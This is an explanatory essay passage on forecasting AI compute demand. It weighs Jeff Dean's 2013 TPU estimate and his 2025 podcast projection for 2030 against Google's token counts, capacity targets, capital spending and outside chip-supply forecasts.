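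Google's engineers also misjudged other uses of the chip. In 2014 offline image processing was one of the applications driving the project, and some developers expected interactive services to work with large batches. Image networks ended up as a twentieth of the TPU's work. Demand from interactive services was unexpectedly high, and their developers insisted on fast responses. The LSTM1 developers tightened their response-time limit from 10 milliseconds to 7 when they moved to the TPU. These misjudgements did Google little harm because the TPU was never specific to speech and speeds up matrix multiplication, which all these networks rely on.

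Speech recognition meanwhile came to need less server computing, even without the TPU. Sak and colleagues reported in 2015 that Google's new recognizer processed longer stretches of audio and ran less often, which drastically reduced computation. A network that runs every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10 does a third of the arithmetic for the same number of weights. In 2019 Google released a recognizer for its Gboard keyboard that runs entirely on the phone, without a server, at first only in American English on Pixel phones.

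Google has not published how many minutes of speech its servers handle or how much work has moved to phones, so the size of the reduction is unknown. It is also unknown whether people ever came to talk to their phones for three minutes a day.

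## Forecasting AI compute from the 2013 example, 2025 and 2026

The TPU gave Dean a reputation for anticipating demand for computing. In February 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him to forecast that demand for 2030 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer, the other guest, co-leads Gemini, Google's family of language models, with Dean.

### Dean's three factors

Patel called the first TPU a famous example of "anticipating a level of demand for compute" that wasn't obvious at the time. Neither he nor Dean mentioned voice search or the three minutes a day. Patel then asked what a Fermi estimate of the compute needed by 2030 would be if AI models became the backbone of Google's services.

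Dean's answer covered only inference. A model can often give a better answer with more computation, so a request could need 50, 100 or 1,000 times as much for the same amount of output. He guessed that 10% or 20% of computer users had discovered conversational AI, and expected wider and heavier use to add "another order of magnitude or two". Models would probably also get bigger, adding another one or two orders of magnitude. He rounded the first two factors to two orders of magnitude each as he went along.

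| Factor | Lowest | As Dean rounded it | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per request | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wider and heavier use | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger models | 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 |
| Product | 5,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 10 million |

Dean's rounded figures multiply to growth of 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> over five years, or 10 to 16 times as much compute every year, though he did not do the multiplication himself. He gave no starting point, so his factors can't be converted into a number of operations or chips. Patel asked for global inference in 2030 "in flops" (floating-point operations), but Shazeer took that question and Dean never gave a total.

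The second factor, 100, comes more from heavier use per person than from new users. Going from 10% or 20% of computer users to all of them would multiply the number of users by five to ten, so each person would also have to use AI 10 to 20 times as much.

### Shazeer's budget

Shazeer began by asking what fraction of world GDP people will decide to spend on AI. He imagined a personal assistant that sees what its owner sees and gets perhaps 5 or 10 IQ points smarter each time the owner doubles the spending on compute. The owner could pay $10 a day, or $20 for a smarter assistant. He then assumed that artificial engineers would make world GDP a hundred times larger, added the sun's power output and robots that build datacenters, and concluded that the compute used to help each person would be "astronomical".

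That isn't a number either, but the budget it implies can be calculated. Ten dollars a day is $3,650 a year. A billion subscribers would pay $3.65 trillion, about 3% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion, and eight billion would pay about a quarter of it. So the method gives a very large budget even without the hundredfold growth. Converting that budget into operations requires a price for compute in 2030, which Shazeer did not give. Dean's method, by contrast, estimates how much compute people would use but not who would pay for it.

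Dean said he wasn't sure he completely agreed, but that even getting partway there would take a lot of compute, so the hardware had to be as cheap as possible. Patel asked whether Google's building plans were aggressive enough, but Dean declined to comment on future spending.

### Tokens and users

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). That is 6.7 times as many. A host of the Latent Space podcast calculated that someone who talks for eight hours a day produces at most about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 100 million people talking for three minutes a day each would produce 63 billion tokens a day, which Google now processes in under a minute.

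Token counts reflect Dean's first two factors together, because a model that works longer on a request usually does so by generating extra tokens before it answers. His rounded figures for those factors multiply to a 10,000-fold increase over five years, or 6.3-fold a year. Growth in the first year almost exactly matched that rate. But one year is a short test, and growth has been slowing. Google's count had risen about fiftyfold between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

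The token count for software developers and companies that connect directly to Google's models has grown more slowly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that it rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, a factor of about 4.6. Both counts measure what Google served, which may be less than what people wanted. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said the company was still "supply constrained".

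New users account for only a small part of the growth. The Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the same twelve months, a rise of 54%. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, already had 2.5 billion in May, according to Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) CEO at I/O*. About six billion people are online, so the app's user base could grow about sixfold at most, and that of AI Overviews less than threefold. The rest of the growth has to come from heavier use. Pichai said in July that the app's daily users had tripled in a year, a sign that people are using it more often.

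In 2013, the length of a day limited how much speech recognition one person could use. Someone who talked to a phone around the clock would have used 480 times the assumed three minutes. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task of many steps, can keep working while its owner sleeps, and one person can run many of them. This makes Dean's hundredfold figure easier to believe than it would be for people typing questions, but it also means usage per person, the only input that common sense could have limited, no longer has an obvious upper limit.

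### Compute per request and larger models

Google does not publish the average amount of computation per request. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, an on-stage interview from 2025, Dean said that some problems merit 10,000 times as much compute as others, and that "you shouldn't spend 10,000 times as much compute on everything". The average therefore depends on the share of requests that get the extra compute. If one request in a hundred takes 10,000 times the compute and the rest are unchanged, the average rises about a hundredfold, which is Dean's rounded figure. If one in ten thousand does, the average doubles.

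The cost of ordinary searches has gone down. Pichai reported in July 2026 that a response in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, cost less than at any time since its launch, even though its models had improved. He credited engineering and hardware, so the number of operations per response may have fallen by less than the cost, or not at all.

The factor for larger models looks the weakest of the three, because a model can grow a hundredfold without the typical request needing a hundred times as much compute. Dean favours sparse models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. The Latent Space notes put that part at 1% to 5%, so a model with a trillion weights does as much arithmetic per token as a model that uses all of its 10 to 50 billion. Google also trains small models to imitate large ones (distillation). Dean told the podcast that for several generations this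 had made the new small model, Flash, at least as good as the previous large one.

Fanelli, the podcast's other host, asked whether most people would eventually be content with the small models. Dean replied that they would be only if they kept asking for the same things, and in his experience people ask for more as the models improve. He now gives the models much harder coding tasks than he did a year ago. Dean has an interest in the answer, but the token counts are consistent with it.

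Cheaper serving offsets much of this growth. Pichai said in the *Q4 earnings call* that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, a factor of about 4.5. If tokens grow 6.7 times while the cost per token falls by that factor, the total bill rises by only about half. This comparison is rough because the two periods overlap only partly.

### Capacity and money

Google has a target for AI capacity that can be compared directly with Dean's factors. Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, told employees in November 2025 that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months to reach "the next 1000x in four to five years", according to Fortune (2025), citing a CNBC report. Doubling every six months would multiply capacity by 1,024 in five years, but by only 256 in four.

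Dean's rounded product is 100 to 1,000 times larger than that. Vahdat's target period started nine months later, which explains a factor of about three. Some of the remaining difference could come from definitions, since serving capacity can grow without new chips when models get more efficient. Even so, the target is hard to read as a plan for a 10<sup>5</sup>-fold increase.

Vahdat wanted the thousandfold increase at the same cost and power consumption, according to TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months*. But S&P Global (2026) reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled in a year, to $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and still more in 2027.

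If that spending doubled every year, one company would spend $3.2 trillion in 2030, equal to nearly 3% of today's world economy. That is only 32 times as much spending, so for compute to grow by 10<sup>5</sup>, each dollar would have to buy about 3,000 times as much compute. In the Sequoia interview, Dean thought inference hardware could become 10 to 1,000 times more efficient. The top of that range is too low by a factor of about three.

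Alphabet is nonetheless committing itself for years ahead. PPC Land's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that the company's October filing listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity. Signed contracts are better evidence of what Google expects than a remark at a staff meeting, though they do not show that the customers will come.

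In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, an outside group, published a *Compute Forecast* with its *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast estimated how many advanced chips the world's factories could make and how much each generation would improve. The number of chips would grow about 1.65 times a year and their performance about 1.35 times, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year, or tenfold by the end of 2027. Extending that rate to the end of 2030, which the forecast does not do, gives a factor of roughly 100.

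| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's three factors, as he rounded them | 2025 to 2030 | 10 to 16 times |
| All tokens Google processes | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 times |
| Tokens for developers and companies | third quarter 2025 to 2026 | 4.6 times |
| Google's target for serving capacity | from November 2025 | 4 times |
| World AI compute, AI Futures Project | March 2025 to December 2027 | 2.25 times |
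| Alphabet's capital spending | second quarter 2025 to 2026 | just over 2 times |

The rates are compatible if efficiency keeps improving. Compute that grows 2.25-fold in a year can serve 6.7 times as many tokens if each token needs a third as much compute, and the reported fall in Gemini's serving costs is larger than that. Dean was instead estimating how much computing people would want if it were available. Such unconstrained demand can grow sixteenfold in a year, which is faster than factories can expand.

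### Did designing a chip turn out to be the right response?

The TPU is now in its eighth generation and has handled training as well as inference since the second. The current generation has two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Dean explained at Sequoia that the two kinds of work are different enough to deserve separate solutions.

For a long time, Google kept TPUs only in its own datacenters and rented them to outside customers there. It now also installs complete TPU systems in customers' buildings and offers TPUs through Oracle. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports more than 100 significant TPU customers. The best known is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Pichai (2025) told investors that Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs. That is several times as many as Google made of the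 first version.

Some of this demand comes from companies that Google has a stake in. Google has invested in Anthropic, and PPC Land notes that a $16.8 billion contract in Alphabet's backlog is with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Those customers need the chips, but their orders are weaker evidence than orders from unaffiliated companies.

Other large companies also designed their own AI chips, with mixed results. Amazon announced its first inference chip in 2018 and has since built others for training. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had dropped an early inference chip after a small trial went badly and had instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. Meta later got its own chips working for recommendations. Microsoft's second AI chip was reportedly delayed from 2025 to 2026, and the company introduced it as Maia 200 in January 2026. OpenAI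 announced a custom chip with Broadcom in October 2025.

Meta was right that it would need a great deal of inference, but its chip still failed. Unlike the TPU story, Meta's case shows that predicting demand is separate from deciding whether to design a chip. A company can tell from a sound estimate of demand that it will need hardware, but whether to design or buy it depends on how good its engineers are and what else is for sale.

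Companies also still buy chips. Nvidia reported in November 2025 that its revenue from computing chips and systems had grown 56% in a year. Google rents out Nvidia's newest systems alongside its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google.

Chips are also no longer the only bottleneck. In September 2026, Broadcom, which helps companies develop custom AI chips, gave a forecast that some analysts found conservative. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said "We can ship significantly more", and that the question was whether customers could deploy the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) attributes the cautious forecast to datacenter site availability and supply constraints. Dean's 2013 worry about having to build datacenters has therefore returned, and a better chip now only partly resolves it.

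### Is 2013 a fair precedent?

Like Patel, Fanelli and Ross treat the estimate as a model for later ones. Fanelli brought it up when asking how Google now weighs its best models against the cost of deploying them. The answer covered Google's product range but included no new calculation. Ross treats the estimate as one case of a general pattern, the "success-disaster", a view that suits his business interests because he founded a company that sells inference chips.

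People may remember the estimate because the chip succeeded. If another Google engineer made a similar calculation for a product that failed, a podcast host would have no reason to ask about it. The record isn't only successes, though. Google's engineers also published that they had considered special hardware since 2006 and turned it down, and the plan that followed the estimate was too low by a factor of more than ten. Still, without a list of comparable estimates, including the wrong ones, nobody can say how often this kind of reasoning works. Hindsight has also affected how hard the decision seems. Patel said the demand wasn't obvious, while Dean told the Sequoia audience that he had helped start the TPU because "it seemed obvious we would want a lot of compute for inference".

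A second objection is that Dean only calculated what would happen if people talked to their phones for three minutes a day, and never predicted that they would. The calculation was enough for Google's decision, because the chip was not specific to speech and being caught without one would have cost far more than building it. But that doesn't make the scenario a forecast. Dean's 2025 answer is also conditional, with demand growing by these factors if more compute keeps improving the answers and everybody takes up the services. Multiplying the factors shows how much demand would grow in that scenario, but not how likely the scenario is.

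Google also knew how many computers it owned in 2013, so Dean could compare the new load with its fleet and see at once that it was too much. Patel's follow-up was about the whole world, where nobody has such a count and one company's extra chips may reduce another's supply. Google can still compare its own load with its own fleet, and Vahdat's target suggests that somebody there has. Outsiders know the token counts and the spending, but not how much compute each token takes or how much capacity Google already has.
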